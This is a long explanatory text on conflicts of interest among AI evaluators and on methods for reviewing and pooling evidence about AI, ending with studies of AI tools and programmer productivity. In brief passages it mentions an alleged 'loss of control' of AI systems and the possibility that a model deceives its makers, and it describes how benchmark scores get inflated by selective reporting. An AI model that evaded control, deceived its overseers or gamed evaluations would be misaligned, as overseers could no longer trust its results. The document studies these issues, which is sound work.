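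Courts can go further than any of the autumn agreements. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest that, but a judge can order it to produce records on whether there was a wider pattern, a question that its agreement with the July investigators left out.

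## Declaring and managing conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. Someone with access to a developer's records, for example, may have a reason to judge them too kindly or too harshly. An honest expert can have a conflict of interest, so declaring one doesn't imply wrongdoing. But people who rely on the expert's judgement need to know about the tie, and someone other than the expert has to decide what to do about it.

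### Kinds of interest

| Interest | Example | What a declaration should include |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | A developer pays a consultancy to test its model | Amount, dates, and whether the fee depends on the result |
| Equity | An evaluator still owns shares in the AI company she used to work for | Size of the holding, and when she can sell |
| Research funding | A developer pays for a professor's laboratory | Amount, conditions, and who can stop publication |
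| Free access or computing credits | A developer lets an evaluator use its models without charge | Market value, and who can withdraw it |
| Future employment | An evaluator is applying for a job at the company she is assessing | Any application or offer, as soon as it exists |
| Prior public commitments | A researcher has campaigned for a pause in AI development, or has spent years calling such fears nonsense | Positions taken, and posts held in groups that campaign |

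Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that equity in AI companies may be common among evaluators, because some come from these companies and usually cannot sell their shares for a while.

Free access can create a conflict of interest even though no money changes hands. METR acknowledges that its free use of products and its work with non-public models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and it disclosed that people working on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of such companies.

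Prior commitments are harder to deal with, since nearly everyone who knows the field has an opinion about it. A researcher who has warned for ten years that AI is dangerous, or who has mocked such warnings, would be embarrassed by a review that found the opposite. Financial interests and opinions can also favour the same conclusion. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in September 2026 that "investing in fear is not that helpful". This view suits her employer, but many scientists with no such employer would agree with it.

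### What medicine knows about funding and results

In medicine, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, pooled earlier comparisons of study results by funding source. Drug and device studies sponsored by a manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, we would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored studies to do so.

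The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they did better on blinding. A sponsor can instead influence the result by choosing the question. Heres and colleagues (2006) found that, in trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, 90% of the sponsored ones favoured the sponsor's drug. Olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine, depending on who paid for the trial. A sponsor can get this result without faking anything, for example by giving the rival drug at an unsuitable dose. An AI developer has similar freedom in choosing the harness and competing models for a comparison.

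Personal ties are also associated with favourable results. Ahn and colleagues (2017) examined 195 drug trials and found that a lead investigator had financial ties to the manufacturer in 76% of the positive trials but only 49% of the negative ones. The association held after they accounted for who funded the trial. Hansen and colleagues (2019) found that systematic reviews by people with financial conflicts were about twice as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The evidence is weaker for advisory committees, which are the closest parallel to an AI panel. Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) estimated that committee reports with conflicts were 1.2 times as likely to be favourable, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.45, so there may be no effect.

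These are all associations. A company may sponsor the drugs most likely to work, and it may hire a doctor because she already believes in its product. The figures are also weak evidence about any single study. If 50 out of 100 independent studies are favourable anyway, sponsorship is a reason to examine a favourable study more closely, but not to discard it. The effect may differ in size in AI, where there are far fewer independent studies to compare.

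### From declaration to separate funding

Suppose a health ministry appoints nine people to review whether chatbots can safely tell patients how urgently they need a doctor. It could manage their interests in six steps:

1. Declare. Before her appointment, each candidate lists her own ties from the past few years and those of close family. She updates the list when anything changes.
2. Publish. The ministry puts the declarations online, with amounts and dates, so that outsiders can spot omissions.
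3. Assess. Someone outside the panel decides how closely each tie bears on the question. Shares in a company that sells medical chatbots matter a great deal here, but an old grant for research on traffic cameras probably doesn't.
4. Recuse. A member who owns such shares takes no part in drafting or voting on the conclusions, and the minutes say so.
5. Balance the group. The ministry picks a chair and a majority without financial ties, and includes people who disagree about AI. Cochrane has gone further since 2020 and requires at least two-thirds of a review's authors to be free of conflicts.
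6. Separate the funding. The money comes from the ministry's own budget, or from a pool to which developers contribute without choosing the reviewers.

Disclosing a conflict of interest without the later steps can make advice worse. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret, and about $24 if they had to disclose it. Disclosure may have made them feel free to exaggerate, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. This was a laboratory game with small sums, so the size of the effect may be different for expert panels.

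### How three international bodies do it

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) all collect declarations of interest from their experts but differ in who can read them.

| | EMA | WHO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the declarations | Anyone; the agency publishes each expert's form | WHO staff read the forms; other participants and readers of the report learn of relevant interests | Only those who review the forms |
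| Who assesses them | The agency | WHO's secretariat | A standing committee for the panel's leaders; working group bureaus for authors |
| What can follow | Restrictions on certain tasks or products, or exclusion | Full participation, partial exclusion or total exclusion | The person resolves the conflict or gives up the role |
| Opinions | The rules concern ties to the drug and device industries | The form asks about posts, paid or unpaid, in which the expert defended a position | A sincere view without personal gain is not a conflict; author teams should include a range of views |

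The European Medicines Agency has had a written policy on competing interests since 2004, and the current version (European Medicines Agency, 2024) took effect in May 2025. The agency aims to restrict experts with competing interests without losing access to the best expertise (*Handling competing interests*). Most restrictions for past interests last about three years. A planned job also counts as a competing interest. If a committee member says he is going to work for a drug company, the agency immediately bars him from evaluating medicines and may check whether his earlier reviews were sound, Applied Clinical Trials reported after an earlier revision of the policy.

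Experts use a WHO form to declare any pay and research support from the past four years. They fill it in before a meeting, while there is still time to replace someone. The final report includes a summary of relevant interests, but not the form.

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review criticised it for having none. The panel promises confidentiality, which may encourage people to declare more than they would in public. It also usefully distinguishes a conflict of interest, which it has to resolve, from a strongly held view, which it balances with other views. Under this rule, a campaigner against AI development has no conflict merely because of her beliefs, but a paid job with a campaign group could be one.

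The EMA's approach is the best fit for disputes about AI, because a doubter can look up an expert's form and compare it with other records. Under the IPCC's approach, the doubter has to trust the committee, and the parties to these disputes lack that trust. Public forms do reduce experts' privacy, and people who work on AI risk may have reason to fear harassment, but a panel using the EMA model can still leave out home addresses and the names of relatives.

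### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. That day, a new version of Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems, and it had the solutions to all except a hold-out set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing.

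Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Epoch later admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

The funding gave Epoch a reason to please its customer, OpenAI, which could have used its access to the answers to raise its score. A company could keep its promise not to train on the problems and still test many versions of a model on them, then announce the best result. The funding and access don't show that OpenAI did any of this.

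In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it solved only about 10% of the problems. OpenAI's own test in December had used a different version of the model, an earlier set of problems and probably more computation. These differences could entirely explain the lower score, which some people took as proof of cheating.

A hold-out set gives better evidence than a declaration, because it lets outsiders test directly whether the tie affected the score, by comparing results on problems that OpenAI had with results on problems that it did not. In January 2026 Epoch reported such a comparison for GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The model solved 5 of the 28 problems to which OpenAI had access, and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had held back. Training on the available problems should have produced the opposite pattern. However, the numbers are small, the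 held-back problems may have been easier, and the result does not rule out an effect on the score of o3, which is a different model.

Epoch could have avoided most of the damage by naming its funder in November and telling contributors who would own their work. If OpenAI had refused those terms, Epoch could have turned down the money.

### Accenture and Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays for it directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership. The group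 promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies, so Accenture benefits when customers trust Claude. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". The arrangement can be compared with its three minimum conditions:

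- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator. Accenture meets this condition.
- The evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business with them", in the letter's words. Accenture does not meet this one, unless a joint business group counts as insignificant.
- The evaluator should not accept any reward that depends on its findings. Neither company has announced such a reward, but a harsh report could cost Accenture sales through the joint group even if Faculty's fee is fixed.

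A well-known conflict of interest in financial auditing involved Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Koivula and Tlaie write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. After Enron collapsed, the United States barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

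In Accenture's defence, its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so it can survive losing one client more easily than a small nonprofit can. But its decision-makers may care more about their own unit's sales than about the whole firm's. Accenture could reduce the problem by keeping Faculty's evaluators out of the joint group, making sure that no evaluator's bonus depends on the group's sales, and publishing the contract. Anthropic also keeps some control, because it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it has not worked with before, as it told Reuters in a story carried by The Indian Express.

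The commercial tie gives Accenture a reason to be lenient. Evidence that it *was* lenient would have to come from the work itself, for example if a second evaluator checked the same records and found serious problems that Faculty had left out.

### Who should pay evaluators

Anthropic says it is funding Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*).

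METR relies on donations rather than fees, but this doesn't remove all its ties to AI companies. AFP reports that critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR could answer part of this criticism by publishing what it knows about its donors' holdings in AI companies.

The best evidence for pooled funding comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment there (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to recheck some readings.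 These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then reduced their emissions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pool. A chimney reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its makers. Still, an AI scheme could copy all three features. Developers would pay into a fund according to their size, an independent body would assign the evaluators, and a second team would repeat part of the work. Even with a pool, developers would still control access to their models.

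Industry funding need not compromise inspections if the incentives are right. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 German entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system. An insurer loses money when a boiler it covers explodes, so it has a reason to want strict inspections.

### The UN panel's unpublished interests

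The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and writes yearly assessments for governments. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members to keep doing so afterwards. A June draft by the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure, though it explicitly covered "potential and perceived" conflicts as well as actual ones. The resolution does not require anyone to publish what members disclose. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the resolution also left the panel's rules of procedure open, whereas at the IPCC a plenary of governments decides on the conflict-of-interest policy.

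Some members' company ties are public anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology company, including Barral and Microsoft's Girmaw Abebe Tadesse. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) named both when the panel was selected. Ukraine's representative also raised a potential conflict over a member's ties to a government. According to the United Nations record of the vote, he said the expert nominated by Russia managed a leading state-owned bank.

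In July 2026, five researchers at Umeå University criticised the panel's first report for not explaining the panel's independence. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) found that the report included no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund), but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". They asked for published declarations, a standing committee with rules on recusal, and pooled funding, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular output.

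On 25 September, Byline Times (2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, after the outlet exposed what its headline called the panel's ties to "OpenAI and Anthropic Funders". Before that, the UN's public position, set out in its *FAQ*, was that members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and that this helps to keep their advice impartial. The *FAQ* adds that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

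Members may have declared all their interests to the UN, but the public can't check because those interests are unpublished. By accepting the word "conflicts", the UN accepts that some ties could bias a judgement, but this does not show that any sentence in the report is wrong. A tie to a company's funder is also less direct than a salary from the company. A philanthropist may own shares in a developer and also fund research into its dangers, so it isn't obvious in which direction her funding would bias a scientist.

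The report's content doesn't settle the matter either. Tucker and colleagues observe that its emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk matches the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises the report's definition of AI for leaving out the people who build the systems, an omission that would benefit developers if it benefited anyone. Both patterns could come from bias or from members' honest judgement of the evidence. To tell which, an outsider would need to know who drafted the relevant passages, what ties they had, and whether colleagues without such ties objected.

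Tucker and colleagues disclose at the end of their article that Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and that the website that published the article has received grants from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy behind one of the panel's funders. Readers can take these ties into account and still check the argument themselves.

### Keeping the people who know most

Strict rules could exclude the people who understand the subject best. The European drug industry's federation warns in Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts* that a strict reading of the European Medicines Agency's policy could worsen "significant workforce challenges". The federation has its own interest in looser rules, but the problem is real, and it is probably worse in AI. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems,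 told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with company staff during their careers.

Others consider any tie unacceptable. Under the rules for the EU's scientific panel on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), its experts should be independent of any AI provider. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that conflicts on that panel would be impossible to "actively manage", because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics. It adds that companies could successfully challenge decisions if the panel is not objectively impartial. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflicts of interest can damage even a competent panel's report.

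A panel can use the knowledge of an expert with a conflict of interest without giving her a vote. The WHO's cancer agency, IARC, does this when it assesses whether a substance causes cancer. It can include a small number of "invited specialists", who have important knowledge but also a conflict. They answer questions and join the discussion, but do not draft the sections on cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a looser approach that would allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group, with a separate advisory council for companies.

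IARC's approach suits AI better when the panel is judging a developer's own product, because three allies in a small working group could heavily influence its text. The cap is reasonable for broader topics, such as how hospitals use AI, where an engineer from one company has less to gain from any particular conclusion. In either case, an employee may be able to tell the panel only what her employer permits. The panel should ask her what she is not free to discuss and publish her answer next to her declaration.

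## Finding all the studies and combining them

A panel with no conflicts of interest can still get the answer wrong if it reads only the studies its members already know. Those tend to be the studies that made the news, often because their results were surprising. A systematic review avoids this by searching for all the relevant studies.

A good question to try this on is whether AI tools make professional programmers more productive. Output doubled in one careful study, and AI slowed the work by a fifth in another, so enthusiasts and sceptics can each cite a study that supports their view.

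### Where to look

In medicine, a few large databases of journal articles contain most of the trials a reviewer needs. Evidence about AI is more scattered:

- Databases such as Scopus index journal and conference papers. They are easy to search by keyword, but a paper may reach them long after developers have replaced the model it tested.
- Preprint servers such as arXiv and SSRN hold papers that researchers post before peer review.
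- Developers publish system cards and research posts on their own sites. A reviewer has to go through the sites one by one, and should save dated copies because companies can edit the pages.
- Evaluators such as METR and government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute post some results only on their own sites.
- Blogs and forums contain few full studies, but people there often find errors in the ones published elsewhere.
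- Registries list planned studies, including some whose results never appeared.

Reviewers then check the reference lists of the studies they have found, look for later papers that cite them, and ask experts which studies are missing.

Accepting only peer-reviewed work would be simpler but would exclude most of the recent evidence. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) catalogues AI risks from 74 published frameworks, found mainly through a systematic search. Only 25 of them are journal articles. Even if the eight conference papers count as reviewed, requiring peer review would have excluded the other 41, which are preprints and reports. It would also exclude METR's latest trial with programmers, which METR published as a web page.

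Reviewers can include a study without trusting it, because they have to check each one for flaws anyway, and peer review is a poor substitute for that check. They can also work out their conclusion with and without the studies that haven't been peer-reviewed and report whether it changes.

### Choosing studies and extracting the data

Reviewers use inclusion rules to decide which studies count. For the question about programmers, they might accept any study that compares experienced programmers' work with and without a named AI tool, measures time or output, and collected its data after January 2025. The collection date matters more than the publication date because a paper published in 2026 may describe a tool from 2024. The rules should also ensure that each trial is counted only once, even if it appears as a preprint, a blog post, a conference paper and many news stories.

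Two people then independently apply the rules to each title and abstract, and to the full text of the studies that remain. When in doubt, they keep the study, since they can still exclude it later. *GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in systematic reviews, says a study missed at this stage "may be lost forever".

AI tools can speed up screening, but their advertised accuracy is a poor guide to their usefulness. If 50 of 5,000 records are relevant, a tool that rejects everything is 99% accurate but finds none of the relevant records. Kitchenham and colleagues also cite a review of 29 papers that tested language models on choosing studies. Among the papers that used published reviews as the answer key, only one reported using reviews that could not have been in the model's training data. In the others, the models may have been reproducing answers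 from their training data. Kitchenham and colleagues conclude that AI is useful for screening under human oversight, but that reviewers judging bias or the strength of evidence should use it only to check human work.

Reviewers copy the same details from each remaining study into a form: the participants, the tool and its version, the dates, the comparison, the outcome, the result with its uncertainty, and the funder. Two people should do this step separately too, because mistakes are easy to make. For example, METR (2026) reports "a speedup of -18%" for some of its programmers, meaning that they took 18% less time. A reviewer who read the phrase literally would record a slowdown.

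Reviewers also appraise each study for bias. They ask whether the tool was randomly assigned, whose results are missing, who measured the outcome, and whether the researchers chose that outcome before seeing the data. Medicine has standard forms for this, but according to Kitchenham and colleagues, software engineering has no agreed instrument for many of its types of study. Reviewers of AI evidence therefore have to write their own criteria, preferably before they know how each study will rate.

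### The AI Risk Repository as a worked search

Slattery and colleagues built the AI Risk Repository, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), by doing a full search for frameworks that classify AI risks. A search for measurements works in the same way.

They registered a protocol in April 2024 and later disclosed that they had added two exclusion rules after registering it. Their search required each record to contain at least one term from each of three groups: terms for AI, terms such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and the terms "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They ran the search on Scopus and seven preprint servers on 4 April 2024 and kept only documents in English.

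| Stage | Documents |
|---|---|
| Unique records, including those from reference lists and experts | 17,288 |
| Titles and abstracts screened | 7,945 |
| Full texts assessed | 91 |
| Included from the original search | 43 |
| Added later on experts' recommendations | 31 |
| Total in the 2026 edition | 74 |

Nobody read the remaining 9,343 records. The screeners used software that learns from their first decisions and moves the most promising records to the front of the queue, and they stopped when they met certain conditions, such as seeing 50 irrelevant records in a row. As a check, they had picked four key papers that any good search should find. One did not turn up because a bug had placed it several thousand records further down. They switched to a different ranking model, which put the missing paper among the first two records. Without the list of known papers, they might have stopped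 too early without noticing.

A keyword search of databases alone would have missed more than half of the 43 documents in the first version. The search found 21, another 13 came from following references and citations, and 9 came from experts.

Other parts of the process were weaker. The two screeners practised on 23 records and agreed on 21 (91%), but they would have agreed on about 82% by chance if each had rejected nine records in ten at random. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in an earlier edition also called *The AI Risk Repository*, explain that one person screened the full texts and a second person checked 10% of them, about nine documents. Team members also extracted and coded the risks individually, and the 2026 edition acknowledges that doing this in duplicate would have reduced the chance of error.

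The source list has grown in four versions, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

| Version | Frameworks added | Total frameworks | Risk entries added |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 43 | about 770 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 56 | about 300 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 65 | about 600 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 74 | about 200 |

The current edition, published in March 2026, has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The edition with 65 documents had 1,612, so the last update added a net 113 entries, fewer than the announced 200. In November 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public description still said "more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks". Anyone who cites a total should say which edition it comes from.

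The additions since April 2024 were also found differently from the original 43. Slattery and colleagues have not described a second database search, but they received 122 recommendations from experts and accepted 31. These additions therefore depend on whom the experts know and who thinks to write in.

The catalogue's 1,725 entries describe fewer than 1,725 distinct risks, because they come from overlapping frameworks and a risk such as leaking private data appears many times under different names. When the team sorted the entries, it also discarded 87 that did not fit its definition of a risk. The number of frameworks that mention a risk doesn't show how likely or serious it is. Only 7% of the frameworks cover the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, perhaps because most were written before such systems were common.

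### When only the best result appears

Even a perfect search finds only what people have made available. Reporting bias is the distortion caused by publishing favourable results more often than others.

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few companies test several variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

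Picking the best of several equally good variants inflates the score through luck, just as picking the best of several prompts does. If the random noise in each score has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the expected excess of the published score over the true one is:

| Variants tested | Expected inflation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
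| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | about 2.0σ |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the Arena itself by submitting two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error (σ) is about 11 points, so the best of 10 identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high.

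The paper's simulations suggest larger gains, but the reported sizes are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The simulated variants also differ in true quality, so part of the gain is real. A company that tests ten different models and releases the best has done nothing wrong, provided it doesn't present the winning score as the only one.

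The calculation assumes independent errors. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so when they all take the same test, picking the best inflates the score less. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of related models. It was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random sample, and 0.92 when they treated the subjects within one test as the random sample. For the best of 10, these correlations reduce the inflation from 1.54σ to about 1.1σ and 0.4σ respectively. On the Arena, each variant gets different users and prompts, so the errors there are probably closer to independent.

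A reviewer usually cannot find out how many variants a company tried. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants would make a published lead statistically insignificant. They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, where models answer fixed sets of questions. The third-placed model's lead on an older version of the board would no longer be significant if its developer had tried three or more variants. Of 394 leads over the next model down, 391 were too small to be significant even with no hidden variants.

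Academics, like developers, can introduce reporting bias, because an absurd failure may be easier to publish than a finding that a model works as advertised. Reviewers can look for registered studies whose results were never published, ask developers how many versions they tested, and check whether small studies show larger effects than big ones. That last check needs about ten studies to be informative, and most questions about AI have fewer.

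### Pooling, and what an average can hide

When several studies measure the same thing in the same way, reviewers can pool them into one estimate. The usual method gives each study a weight equal to one divided by the square of its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in its result. More precise studies therefore count for more:

> weight = 1 / (standard error)²
>
> pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights
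>
> standard error of the pooled effect = 1 / √(sum of weights)

In an invented example, two trials measure how an AI tool changes the number of tasks programmers finish in a week. Trial A finds an effect of 0.10, or 10% more tasks, with a standard error of 0.05. Trial B finds −0.20, or 20% fewer, with a standard error of 0.10.

1. The weights are 1/0.05² = 400 for A and 1/0.10² = 100 for B.
2. The pooled effect is (400 × 0.10 + 100 × −0.20) / 500 = 0.04.
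3. Its standard error is 1/√500, or about 0.045, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.13.

The two trials found effects in opposite directions, each about twice its standard error. A summary of them would report that the tool has little or no effect, which neither trial found.

I² measures this kind of disagreement. It estimates how much of the variation between the results goes beyond what chance would produce. To calculate it, a reviewer first adds up the squared distances of the studies from the pooled effect, multiplied by their weights. The total is called Q. If the studies differ only by chance, Q should be about one less than the number of studies, *k*:

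> I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or zero if this is negative

In the example, Q = 400 × 0.06² + 100 × 0.24² = 7.2, so I² = 6.2/7.2, or 86%. The conflict between the trials is probably real, and a reviewer should look for the cause before reporting any average. Perhaps A tested beginners and B tested experts. If so, the average of 0.04 describes neither group, and the useful finding is that the tool helps beginners and hinders experts.

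Some reviewers switch to a "random-effects" model, which assumes that the true effect varies from study to study and so weights the studies more equally. A common version of this method changes the pooled effect in the example to −0.04, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.26. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, but the average has changed sign because of a statistical choice, which is a good reason not to put it in a headline.

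I² is very imprecise with only two studies, and it doesn't show how large a disagreement is in practical terms. Two huge trials with effects of 0.10 and 0.12, each with a standard error of 0.005, would have an I² of 88%, though hardly anyone choosing a tool would care about the difference.

### Four studies of AI and programmers

Sceptics usually cite METR's 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Random assignment makes this strong evidence about those developers and the tools of early 2025.

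METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they were withholding some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit.

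*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The study measures output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for review. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and compares each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues whose use did not change. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI. It reached 1.5 times the earlier level under the study's strictest controls, and about twice that level after roughly nine months of use.

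This study did not assign the tools at random, and early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on use, so He and colleagues suggest treating the gains as an upper bound. Developers knew that management was counting pull requests, which gave them a reason to produce more. But the additional pull requests were larger than before, and the share of changes developers later had to undo stayed flat. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, however, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

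Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work through to finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

| Study | Tools | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 trial | Those of February to June 2025 | Time per task | 19% more |
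| METR, follow-up | Those of late 2025, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex | Time per task | 18% less (returning developers), 4% less (new ones) |
| He and colleagues | Cursor, then Claude Code, up to April 2026 | Pull requests per developer | 12% more at first, about double after nine months |
| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | AI coding tools | Coding activity, releases and downloads | Up to 180% more activity, 30% more releases, no matching rise in downloads |

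These results can all be true. A programmer who takes longer over each task may still submit more changes if she runs several AI agents at once, and a company can submit twice as many changes without releasing twice as much software. Averaging time per task, pull requests and downloads would not measure anything.

Even the METR results, which share an outcome, shouldn't be pooled. A rough calculation from the three published intervals gives 2% more time with AI (interval from 7% less to 12% more), with an I² of about 72%. This treats the three groups as independent, although ten developers took part in both trials. The average mixes tools from early and late 2025, so it doesn't describe any tool that anyone has used. The follow-up's selection problem would also affect the average, and readers who saw only that figure wouldn't know.

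### Combining results without an average

Reviewers can still draw a conclusion from studies like these if they decide in advance how to group them and compare like with like.

They first sort the results by outcome, here into time per task, work submitted, and finished software. Within each group they order the results by the tools' dates and convert them so that a positive number always means an improvement. Converting time per task to tasks per hour also changes the size of the percentage. Taking 18% less time means finishing about 22% more tasks per hour (1/0.82), and taking 19% more time means finishing about 16% fewer (1/1.19).

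Reviewers next look for reasons why the results differ, and check each one against the evidence. One possible reason is the age of the code. A study by He and colleagues found large gains in newer code repositories and hardly any in old ones. METR's first trial took place in established projects, which might explain why it found a slowdown. But the follow-up recruited new developers from smaller and less mature projects, and their measured gain was smaller than that of the returning developers. Because the intervals are so wide and so many tasks are missing, this result neither refutes nor supports the explanation. The date of the tools is a better candidate, because the returning developers went from being slower with AI to being faster with it within a year.

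Surveys belong in a separate group because they are good evidence of what programmers believe but much weaker evidence of output. In METR (2026), a survey published in May, respondents said AI had made them three times as fast at the median and had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew of its earlier finding that developers misjudge how much AI helps them.

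The reviewers then write a conclusion for each outcome. On the four studies above, it might read:

- Time per task: AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down on their own projects. Tools from late 2025 probably sped such developers up, by an unknown amount.
- Work submitted: at one company that was well placed to benefit, developers submitted up to twice as many changes after months of use. How much of this AI caused is uncertain.
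- Finished software: releases rose much less than coding activity, and there is no sign that people downloaded correspondingly more software.

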